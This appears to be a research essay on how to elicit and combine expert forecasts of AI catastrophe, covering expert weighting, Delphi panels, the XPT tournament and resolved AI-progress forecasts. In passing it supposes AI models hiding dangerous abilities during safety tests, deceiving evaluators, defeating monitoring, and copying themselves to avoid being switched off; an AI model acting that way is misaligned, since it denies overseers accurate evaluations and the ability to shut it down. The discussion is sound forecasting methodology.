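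A larger exercise followed in 2018, with 22 experts at workshops in the United States and Britain. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues reported the results in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). For 5°C of warming, the performance-weighted median for the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 was 51 cm, and the 95th percentile was 178 cm. Adding the other causes of sea-level rise brought the 95th percentile above two metres, and they recommended that planners consider rises that large.

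With equal weights, a lone expert can barely affect a 95th percentile. If one of 20 experts is certain that the rise will exceed two metres and the other 19 rule it out, the combined chance is 5%, right at the edge of the reported range. Performance weighting could give that expert all of the weight or none of it.

In the 2018 study, a few seed questions could change which of these happened to an expert. The validation data cover 20 of the experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one version, and for seven of them it ranged from 0% to 100% of the total. They conclude that such tests support performance weighting as a method but not any particular set of weights. The model's good record therefore supports the figure of 178 cm only indirectly.

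Experts at the workshops also estimated how one extreme outcome would affect the probability of another. For example, if Greenland loses ice to the sea faster than an expert's 95th percentile, how likely is surface melting to exceed the expert's 95th percentile for melting too? If the two were independent, the answer would be 5%. Including the experts' answers to such questions raised the estimates by roughly 15%. A panel on AI could similarly estimate whether a sudden jump in capability would make a failure of monitoring more likely.

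### What could serve as a seed question for AI?

Organisers could easily write seed questions about next year's benchmark scores, data-centre spending or the number of reported AI incidents, but an expert who predicts these well may have no special knowledge of whether AI will escape human control. The ice-sheet seed questions at least concerned the experts' own field, where the processes they measure today will also determine the sea level in 2100.

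Better seed questions would address the point on which the experts disagree. If the two dissenters say 50% because they think training produces systems that hide their aims, the organiser could ask how often a new model will deceive its evaluators in a specified test, or how many hidden behaviours a team of auditors will find. Both questions can be resolved within months. If the dissenters predicted the results much better than the majority, that would be some evidence for their view of how AI works, although a catastrophe would require much more than a model deceiving its evaluators in a test.

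AI questions are also less independent than the accuracy score assumes. Suppose AI improves faster than expected for a year, and the true answers to all ten questions land above an expert's median. Nine of them are still inside her 90% range, but her accuracy score is only 0.003, and she would probably get no weight because of a single surprise. The experts who kept their weight would be those who expected rapid progress. If they also tend to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, the combined risk would rise even though nobody had tested their views about danger.

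Ten questions are also very few. Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes about 100 to reliably separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones. The classical model gets more information from each question because experts give ranges, but the swings in the ice-sheet weights suggest that 16 questions can still be too few to choose between individuals.

### Answers that are more common than expected

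The surprisingly popular method needs no seed questions. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than the panel predicted. If 35% say yes but the average prediction was 20%, the method selects yes, even though 65% say no.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, illustrate this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outvoted. Because both groups expect many yes votes, the correct answer, "no", gets more votes than predicted.

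To see why this works, suppose a panel must judge whether an AI model can hide a dangerous ability during safety tests. If it can, 35% of the experts will have seen convincing evidence. If it can't, 10% will have misread something and wrongly believe it can. Every expert knows these percentages and gives the claim a one-in-three chance of being true before looking at their own evidence.

1. By Bayes' rule, experts who have seen apparent evidence raise their probability to 64%, and the others lower theirs to 27%. The first group votes yes and the second votes no.
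2. Each expert predicts a share of yes votes between 10% and 35%, depending on her probability. Yes voters predict 26% and no voters predict 17%.
3. If the model can hide the ability, 35% vote yes and the average prediction is 20%. "Yes" beats the prediction.
4. If it can't, 10% vote yes and the average prediction is 18%. "No" beats the prediction.

The majority says no in both cases, so a vote cannot distinguish them. The experts' average probability is also misleading, because it is only 40% when the claim is true. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method based only on votes and stated confidence can always find the right answer, even with unlimited, perfectly rational respondents. With such respondents, the surprisingly popular answer to a yes-or-no question is always right if they share the same background knowledge and differ only in the evidence each has seen.

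The method also did fairly well with real respondents. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where people also gave their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. The improvement was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge.

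The art prices are the closest of these to a tail scenario, because everyone knows that expensive works are rare. When each person allows for that separately, a majority vote counts the same fact many times. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of the professional panel had only a 10% chance. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%. If AI experts all start from the belief that catastrophes are rare, a majority vote may count that belief many times too.

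However, the researchers knew the right answers in all four subjects, and the experts who disagreed could plausibly have had different information. AI experts may have read the same papers and drawn different conclusions. If the dissenters think that deceptive behaviour in a test is a warning and the majority think it is an artefact of the test, the two groups have different models of the world, and the proof doesn't cover this case. A surprising number of yes votes may then show only that an interpretation is more popular than people realised.

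People can also underestimate the size of a minority for reasons unrelated to whether its view is true. A panel that believed the old claim that nobody in AI worries about extinction would predict very few worried answers, and the method would select the worried answer only because people had misjudged their colleagues. Once everyone had read AI Impacts' surveys, their predictions would improve and the worried answer would no longer be surprisingly common, although the risk would be the same. An organiser who recruits from AI safety forums could get a similar result if the panellists predict what AI researchers in general would say instead of what the panel would say.

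Another difficulty is that the method selects an answer and doesn't give a probability. Hardly anyone would vote that a catastrophe by 2030 is more likely than not. The proof also holds for a lower threshold, so experts could vote yes if they put the chance above 5%. But more yes votes than expected would then imply that the catastrophe will happen, not merely that its chance exceeds 5%. A few unexpected votes are too little evidence for that conclusion. The method is better suited to questions about present facts, such as whether an existing model can hide an ability, because some experts may already have the evidence.

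### Rewarding honesty with the Bayesian truth serum

The surprisingly popular method is based on the Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule that Prelec published in 2004. The rule pays people for accurately predicting the panel's answers. It also adds an amount for their own answer, which depends on the logarithm of that answer's actual share divided by its predicted share. In the example, a yes vote earns ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.56 and a no vote earns ln(0.65/0.80) = −0.21.

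The rule rewards honesty because people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do. The yes voters predicted a 26% share for yes, while the panel as a whole predicted 20%, so each yes voter can expect yes to be more common than the panel predicted. Answering truthfully is then her best strategy if everyone else does too. The rule also discourages people from cheating on the surprisingly popular method by predicting a low share for their favourite answer so that it looks surprising.

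The serum might help with experts who would otherwise repeat the respectable opinion, since it pays them for an honest answer before the outcome is known. But a small bonus won't persuade an engineer to risk her job or break a confidentiality agreement. Both methods also require organisers to keep each person's own view separate from their prediction of the panel's answers. The first LEAP report failed to do this when it presented predicted shares as probabilities.

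### Predicting another group's forecast

Under reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. If she thinks the other group is careful and well informed, her best guess is the answer that careful work on the question would produce. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

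Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on ten questions whose answers would be known within a month, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to prizes for accuracy, prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, or prizes drawn by lottery. These were the median errors, on a scale where lower is better:

| Prize for | Error of best guess | Error over the whole range |
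|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against the truth for best guesses, but it was slightly but significantly worse over the whole range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The test was also easier than a question about AI catastrophe would be, because the superforecasters whom participants had to match were competing for accuracy. When the answer to a question won't be known in time, neither group can be scored against the truth.

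The second study came closer to this situation. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their forecasts of total deaths were much too optimistic. Their combined median forecast for 2020 without any new policy was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

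Forecasters may report their guess of the consensus instead of their own belief. A forecaster who believes that the risk of catastrophe is 20%, but expects the other group's median to be 2%, earns most by writing 2%. If she does, the organiser never learns that she disagreed. In an anonymous survey after the Covid-19 study, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. The average difference was only about 15%, but they were not forecasting AI risk, on which experts differ by factors of a thousand.

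Karger and colleagues recognise that private information causes the same problem. They give the example of a forecaster who finds a useful article in an uncommon language. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it too, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so she should use what she knows. But if her information is a confidential test result that each of them has a 0.1% chance of learning, the chance that all 50 miss it is 95%, and she should ignore it. Even if one of them learns it, their team's median will hardly move unless that person can persuade many teammates.

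Large teams and good track records don't help an expert who thinks everyone else has the wrong model of AI. She may predict their median perfectly while being certain it is wrong. Reciprocal scoring is therefore a poor way to find out whether a minority knows more. It works better for getting people to work hard on a question where they broadly share evidence and assumptions.

Organisers can limit the damage by asking each forecaster for her own probability and her prediction of the other group's median, and paying only for the prediction. The gap between the two would show who knowingly disagrees with the other group, but forecasters would not be rewarded for effort on their own estimates. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues also suggest having forecasters predict which explanations others will find insightful. An organiser could combine these ideas by paying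 sceptics to predict the worried experts' forecasts and best arguments, and paying the worried experts to do the same for the sceptics. Accurate predictions would not show who is right about AI, but if the majority couldn't predict the dissenters' arguments, it would be hard to believe that they had considered and rejected them.

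## Does discussion change minority views, and does it improve the forecast?

If the eight experts who say 1% discuss their reasons with the two who say 50%, the eight may discover something they had missed, or the two may discover a mistake in their own argument. Either change would improve the forecast. But the two may also change their forecast only because they are outnumbered, and then the panel loses their information.

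### How a classic Delphi works

Researchers at RAND developed Delphi around 1950 so that experts could learn from one another without the pressures of a meeting. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classic version, which has these steps:

1. Experts say in their own words which issues matter, and the facilitator merges their answers into one questionnaire.
2. Each expert answers the questionnaire privately, with numbers.
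3. The facilitator sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. Experts may revise their estimates. Those outside the quartiles may have to explain, still anonymously, why they disagree with the majority.
4. The facilitator repeats the last step until the answers settle down, then reports the mean or median of the final round.

The open first round helps elicit tail scenarios because experts can raise dangers the organiser had not thought of. Most organisers skip it to save work, and many also leave out the written explanations.

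If the panel of ten received only a summary of its forecasts, without explanations, everyone would appear to agree, because the median and both quartiles are 1%. The two dissenters would learn that they are far from the others, but the other eight would not learn that anyone dissents. If the two then moved to 10%, the mean would fall from 10.8% to 2.8%, but the median would stay at 1%, and a reader who saw only the medians would think nothing had changed.

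Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people change their minds because of evidence or arguments, from normative influence, where they change to fit in. The two are hard to separate when a panellist sees only the group's median. If eight competent colleagues disagree with her, that is some evidence that she is wrong, so moving towards them can be sensible. The evidence is weaker if all eight based their view on the same report, and she can't tell from the median whether they did.

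### What the experiments found

The main evidence for Delphi comes from comparisons with a simple average of judgments from experts who never interact. Rowe and Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi was more accurate, two in which it was less accurate and two with no substantial difference. Delphi was also more accurate than ordinary group meetings in five studies and less accurate in one.

Only five of the 12 studies that favoured Delphi reported a significant improvement over the rounds, and two of those five may have used the same data. In another five, Delphi did better more often than not, or by an amount that could have been due to chance. In the remaining two, it helped only under some conditions. One of these found that discussion improved forecasts of when an event would occur but not of whether it would, and whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a question of the second kind.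 In one of the studies that found no difference, the panellists all had the same information, so they had little to teach one another, which may also be true of many AI experts.

A better average forecast is also weak evidence that discussion preserved correct minority views. If most outliers are wrong, a panel becomes more accurate when they all move toward the majority view, including the occasional one who was right.

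In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright tested which kind of feedback helps. Some people estimated again without feedback, some first saw the group's averages, and others first read the group's reasons without any averages. People who read reasons changed their forecasts least, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. The other groups made larger changes that did not tend to bring them closer to the truth. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend sending every panellist's reasons along with the average, because people who give the same number may have different reasons for it.

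Sackman, who worked at RAND, where Delphi was developed, called the method's consensus "specious" in *Delphi Critique* (1975). He cited RAND research in which showing participants only the group's median produced as much agreement as showing them the median with arguments. He compared this to Muzafer Sherif's experiments in a dark room, where a fixed point of light seems to drift. People gave very different estimates of the movement when alone, but their estimates soon converged in groups of two or three. Sackman also suspected that holdouts give in to spare everyone another tedious round.

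The comparison is a good warning that agreement is no sign of accuracy. However, Sherif's subjects had only one another's judgments to guide them, whereas an expert may also have data or an argument. Sackman conceded that he had not proved most Delphi results unreliable.

A more recent experiment found much less conformity. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) asked 252 people recruited online ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Each participant then read 6 to 18 other answers with reasons, two thirds of which always opposed their own. Even so, participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out.

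The researchers showed all participants an opposing majority, whether their answers were right or wrong, so the size of the majority contained no information about the truth. Only the reasons could have made people more accurate, and they didn't. The yes-or-no format also ruled out partial concessions, which are easy for an expert who gives probabilities and can move from 50% to 10%. Bolger and colleagues note that opinions in real Delphi surveys usually shift a good deal.

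Delphi should work best if the people who know least change their answers most. This might happen if they are also less confident, since an earlier study of Australian rules football forecasts suggested that less confident people change their answers more readily. In the 2023 experiment, however, confidence made no difference. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but this did not make them significantly more accurate. Recruiting open-minded dissenters may therefore mean that more of them give up their views without improving the forecast.

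The evidence that expertise matters is slightly better. In a 1971 study, separate panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on other questions. A forecast of AI catastrophe spans several fields, so machine-learning researchers may correct one another's mistakes about training methods but reinforce those about how governments would respond.

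### When dissenters leave

A panel can also converge because people drop out. If both dissenters leave the panel of ten after the first round, its mean falls from 10.8% to 1%, although nobody has changed their mind. Rowe and Wright point out that accuracy should improve if the worst forecasters leave, but those who leave may instead be the busiest or least patient. They regard this as an open question. An organiser can investigate it with little extra work by comparing the first-round answers of those who left with those of the people who stayed.

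Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, warn that long procedures drive some panellists away and push some of those who stay into agreeing just to finish. They consider two or three rounds enough for most purposes. One early study found that accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and another found that it rose until the fourth. Rowe and Wright add that if experts have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts, continuing in the hope of a consensus is a mistake.

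### Designs that keep the disagreement

In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi, which is designed to bring out opposing views rather than reconcile them. Khodyakov and colleagues describe organisers deliberately recruiting people with extreme positions, sometimes as many as 50 in all. The panellists suggest policies, rate how desirable and feasible each one is, and explain their ratings. Their comments can add new options to the next round, so an unusual idea can enter late. In a later variant, the dissensus Delphi, a map of the disagreements is itself a result.

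The Finnish researcher Petri Tapio went further in 2003 with a disaggregative Delphi. Instead of averaging the final answers, the analyst uses a clustering algorithm to group experts whose answers to several questions are similar, then writes a scenario for each group. Suppose the panel of ten had also said when they expect human-level AI:

| Experts | Human-level AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
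| Two | 2030 | 50% |
| Four | 2030 | 1% |
| Four | 2070 | 1% |

The averages are 2046 and 10.8%, a combination that nobody on the panel believes. Clustering would give three scenarios: fast and dangerous, fast and safe, and slow and safe. It would also show that the dissenters agree with four of their colleagues about the date, so those six should discuss the danger rather than the pace of progress. But the analyst still has to choose the number of clusters, and with only two, the dissenters might end up grouped with those four colleagues, who disagree with them about the risk.

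Australian researchers developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which keeps individual estimates but adds a real discussion. Each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate. The group then sees the anonymised answers and discusses them with a facilitator, who tries to clear up misunderstandings and bring out evidence but does not seek agreement. Finally, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically. Because the second estimate is private, experts can revise their numbers without telling the group, or keep them even after conceding a point. The discussion is not anonymous, so a famous or talkative colleague can still sway it.

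How organisers rank the results also matters. *Forecasting AI Progress* used a Delphi to choose research questions about AI forecasting. The organisers invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 completed the scoring round. The study protected unusual ideas by keeping questions that only one expert had proposed, but it then listed the questions with their mean importance scores, on a scale of 1 to 5.

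One question was whether forecasters could identify an early date for decision makers to plan around, such as the date by which strong AI has a 10% chance of existing. Its mean score of 3 tied for the lowest on the list, but its scores were also the most spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.51. With eight respondents, that spread is possible only if at least one gave a rating above 4. For example, ratings of 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 would produce exactly the published figures. Some experts therefore probably considered this question about a tail scenario among the most important, despite its low mean. The researchers warned that a low score does not make a question unimportant, and they published the standard deviations, so readers can still see the disagreement.

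### Four months of argument in the XPT

The XPT gave people four months, from June to October 2022, to reconsider their forecasts, whereas most Delphi experiments give them a few minutes. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

The forecasters first worked alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers next merged these into mixed teams, and finally showed each team another team's forecasts and arguments. They offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast better. They used reciprocal scoring for questions too distant to resolve.

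At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause and the superforecasters gave 1%. For a catastrophe from any cause that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%. The groups' forecasts therefore differed by a larger factor for the more extreme event.

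*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. This is striking because the participants had money at stake, plenty of time and an explicit invitation to persuade one another. It also means that the superforecasters, who would be a minority in many groups of AI researchers, did not simply defer to people with more technical knowledge.

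The blogger Scott Alexander objected that many participants may have barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, which also covered a dozen other questions, may have been too little time to absorb them.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this objection in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls only about AI. They published the study in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

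The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All 11 members of the concerned group were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently rules over billions of living people would not count. These were the medians:

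| Question | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

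The concerned group seems to have moved much further than the sceptics in percentage points, but in log odds the sceptics moved about 3% of the way towards the concerned group's starting position, and the concerned group moved about 5% of the way towards the sceptics' starting position. Some of this movement had nothing to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

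The lower rows of the table show that the groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both expected very capable AI this century, and both thought it could well end badly. "Severe harm" included extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in well-being, so the 30% and the 0.12% are compatible. The sceptics mainly thought the danger would take centuries to develop. Several considered even their own low estimates worrying, and one argued that a 1% chance of mass death calls for the same policies as a 25% chance.

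### Looking for evidence that would change minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, events whose occurrence or absence by 2030 would most change their estimates. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI models can copy themselves and avoid being switched off. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates by about 5% on average, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

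A large reduction in the gap is mathematically difficult to achieve, so this result is not necessarily a failure. People with consistent beliefs cannot expect new evidence to raise their estimate on average, because if they did, they should raise it now. If two such people agree on how likely a finding is, the average gap between their estimates after they learn the answer will therefore equal the gap today, unless one outcome reverses which of them has the higher estimate. Resolving a crux narrows the expected gap mainly when they disagree about how likely the finding is.

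Suppose a concerned expert puts the risk at 20% and gives the dangerous finding a 40% chance. The finding would raise her estimate to 35%, and its absence would lower it to 10%. A sceptic with the figures already quoted for the sceptical group puts the risk at 0.1%, gives the finding a 1% chance, and would raise his estimate to 1% if it occurred. Without the finding, he would lower his estimate to 0.09%.

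- If the finding comes, the gap grows from 19.9 to 34 percentage points.
- If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 9.9 points.

The average gap afterwards is 19.5 points, almost unchanged, if the concerned expert is right about the chance of the finding, and 10.2 points, about half the original, if the sceptic is right. For very small probabilities, measuring the gap in percentage points can miss most of what a sceptic has learned. The dangerous finding widens the gap in percentage points, but it also raises the sceptic's estimate tenfold, and the ratio between the two estimates falls from 200 to 35.

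Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to only one group. The concerned participants would have changed their estimates most in response to news about alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) or to a war of at least a year between two major powers. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Popular debate topics, such as the near-term effects of AI on the economy, were weak cruxes for both groups.

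At least half the participants in each group found a question that was fairly informative for them. To show how informative such a question is, Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant whose forecast is 25% and who gives a reassuring event a 20% chance. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A forecaster can therefore be quite willing to change her forecast in response to events and still remain far from her opponents.

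### Why so few people moved

Karger and colleagues favour an explanation close to stubbornness. They think the lack of change in forecasts would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners do, but makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, especially when decades will pass before an outcome could embarrass them. In support, they point out that the forecasters most worried about AI gave extreme answers about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

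Both findings fit motivated reasoning, but they would also appear among honest forecasters with an unusual theory. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses humans should give ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100. And people who hold a view usually think it is more common than others do, which is the tendency the Bayesian truth serum relies on.

Another possible reason the participants did not converge during the project is that the evidence was weak. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. No argument about a technology that doesn't yet exist is likely to be that strong. If that is why they did not converge, the participants were right to keep their forecasts roughly the same until events gave them stronger evidence. The sceptics did say that demonstrations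 of dangerous abilities would change their forecasts. But weak evidence would not explain why the participants began so far apart after seeing much the same public information.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace that starting gap to different world views. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did, who considered them a poor guide to the future.

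Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this difference means. One thought that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, so the long arguments may come from the position itself rather than a taste for theorising. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever their cause, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is too weak. The failure to persuade is less convincing evidence because the institute chose the sceptics for their scepticism, rather than sampling good forecasters at random.

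A third reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out its first point, that humanity will survive only if many things go right, some of them unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that the groups summarised each other's arguments well. That may be true in general, but this omission is central to the dispute. If survival depends on many separate successes, the sceptics are the ones relying on a long chain of steps. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that needs explaining.

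Scientists also often change their views only a little when they debate less momentous subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had taken part in these collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Many better understood when each theory holds, even if neither side had given up its own.

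For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would most likely treat such a change as a sign that their peers had learned something, though they might also follow their peers out of conformity. Either way, the finding suggests that participants expected people they already trusted to influence them more than their opponents' arguments would.

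The sceptics gave the concerned group very little weight. Suppose a sceptic's own theory implied no risk, and her 0.12% forecast came entirely from the possibility that the concerned group was right to say 20%. She would be giving that group a 0.6% chance of being right. She could reply that the organisers had picked its members because they were worried, so she learned nothing new from the existence of 11 worried experts. That is a fair reason not to change her forecast during the project, but it does not justify such confidence on a question where neither side has a record of being right.

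## Have outlying forecasts about AI been more accurate than the aggregate?

Some forecasts about AI have now resolved, and AI has mostly advanced faster than the typical forecaster expected, so people who expected faster progress were often closer to the truth. But these forecasts concern what AI can do, not whether it will cause a catastrophe, and a few successful dissenters don't show how accurate dissenters have been in general.

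### The first resolved questions from the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 XPT had known answers. They covered AI, nuclear and biological weapons, and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

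| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on the AI questions because they expected faster progress, but the same expectation made them less accurate on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 320,000. The actual amount was 10,000 tonnes. Someone who expected every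 technology to advance quickly could therefore have done better on the AI questions without any special insight into AI.

Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The participants' median forecast was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. If accuracy follows a bell curve, about one participant in six would have beaten the median forecast, but nobody could have identified them before the questions resolved.

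Simple rules also did well. Individual forecasters failed to beat either assuming no change or extending the current trend, and even the median forecast did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

### Benjamin Todd's comparison

More forecasts have since come due. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders and he himself had expected. He found that the superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but were still too slow. Some of his comparisons are:

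| Measure | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

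The mathematics forecast was the worst miss. The researchers were forecasting when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's forecast was closer than the aggregate by decades.

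Todd also joined LEAP and forecast that AI would solve 23% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecast as 14%, so Todd was right that his own was unusually high. The outcome is less clear, because the institute reported a best score of 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, while Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. One reader of the institute's post noted that 33% meant solving five problems out of only 15.

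Both scores are far above the median forecast of 14%, but the choice between them affects which outliers were more accurate than the median, because a forecast can also be too high. If the final score were 33%, only forecasts between 14% and 52% would be closer than the median. If it were 53%, forecasts between 14% and 92% would be. A forecast of 80% would therefore be less accurate than the median in the first case and more accurate in the second.

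Not every aggregate was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews another survey, in which the median forecast for the end-of-2025 score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The medians were too low for computer use (a forecast of 60% against an actual 72.6%) and for cybersecurity tasks (62% against 82%).

One panel's median was almost exactly right on a test that another panel badly underestimated. The date of a forecast helps explain such differences. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model gave a median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 that was already too low when the year began, because o3 scored 24%. People who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. But date doesn't explain everything, because in LEAP, which began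 later in 2025, Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was still higher than most panellists' forecasts.

Aggregates have also done well over longer periods. AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. About seven years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the researchers had neither overestimated nor underestimated progress overall. Always expecting faster progress than the aggregate would have helped in 2025, but the earlier survey had no general bias to correct.

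What company leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18, according to Todd. He considers them only a little too optimistic, but that understates a delay that can triple the wait. Their boldest forecasts cannot be checked yet. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in January 2025 that he expected powerful AI within two to three years, so the earliest date he gave is January 2027.

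### "What 2026 Looks Like", five years on

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about AI from 2022 to 2026. He wrote it one year at a time and expected reality to diverge from it quickly. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and remarked that few people had been saying such things in 2021.

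| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2023: the biggest models earn back their training costs within about a year | Right |
| 2024: the United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the controls came in 2022 |
| 2024: nobody trains substantially bigger models | Wrong |
| 2024: the chip shortage eases as new factories open | Wrong |
| 2025: AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Came early, in 2022 |
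| 2025: developers focus on letting models work for longer before they answer | Right |
| 2026: AI assistants become useful for serious work | Right |
| 2026: AI has not accelerated world economic growth | Right so far |
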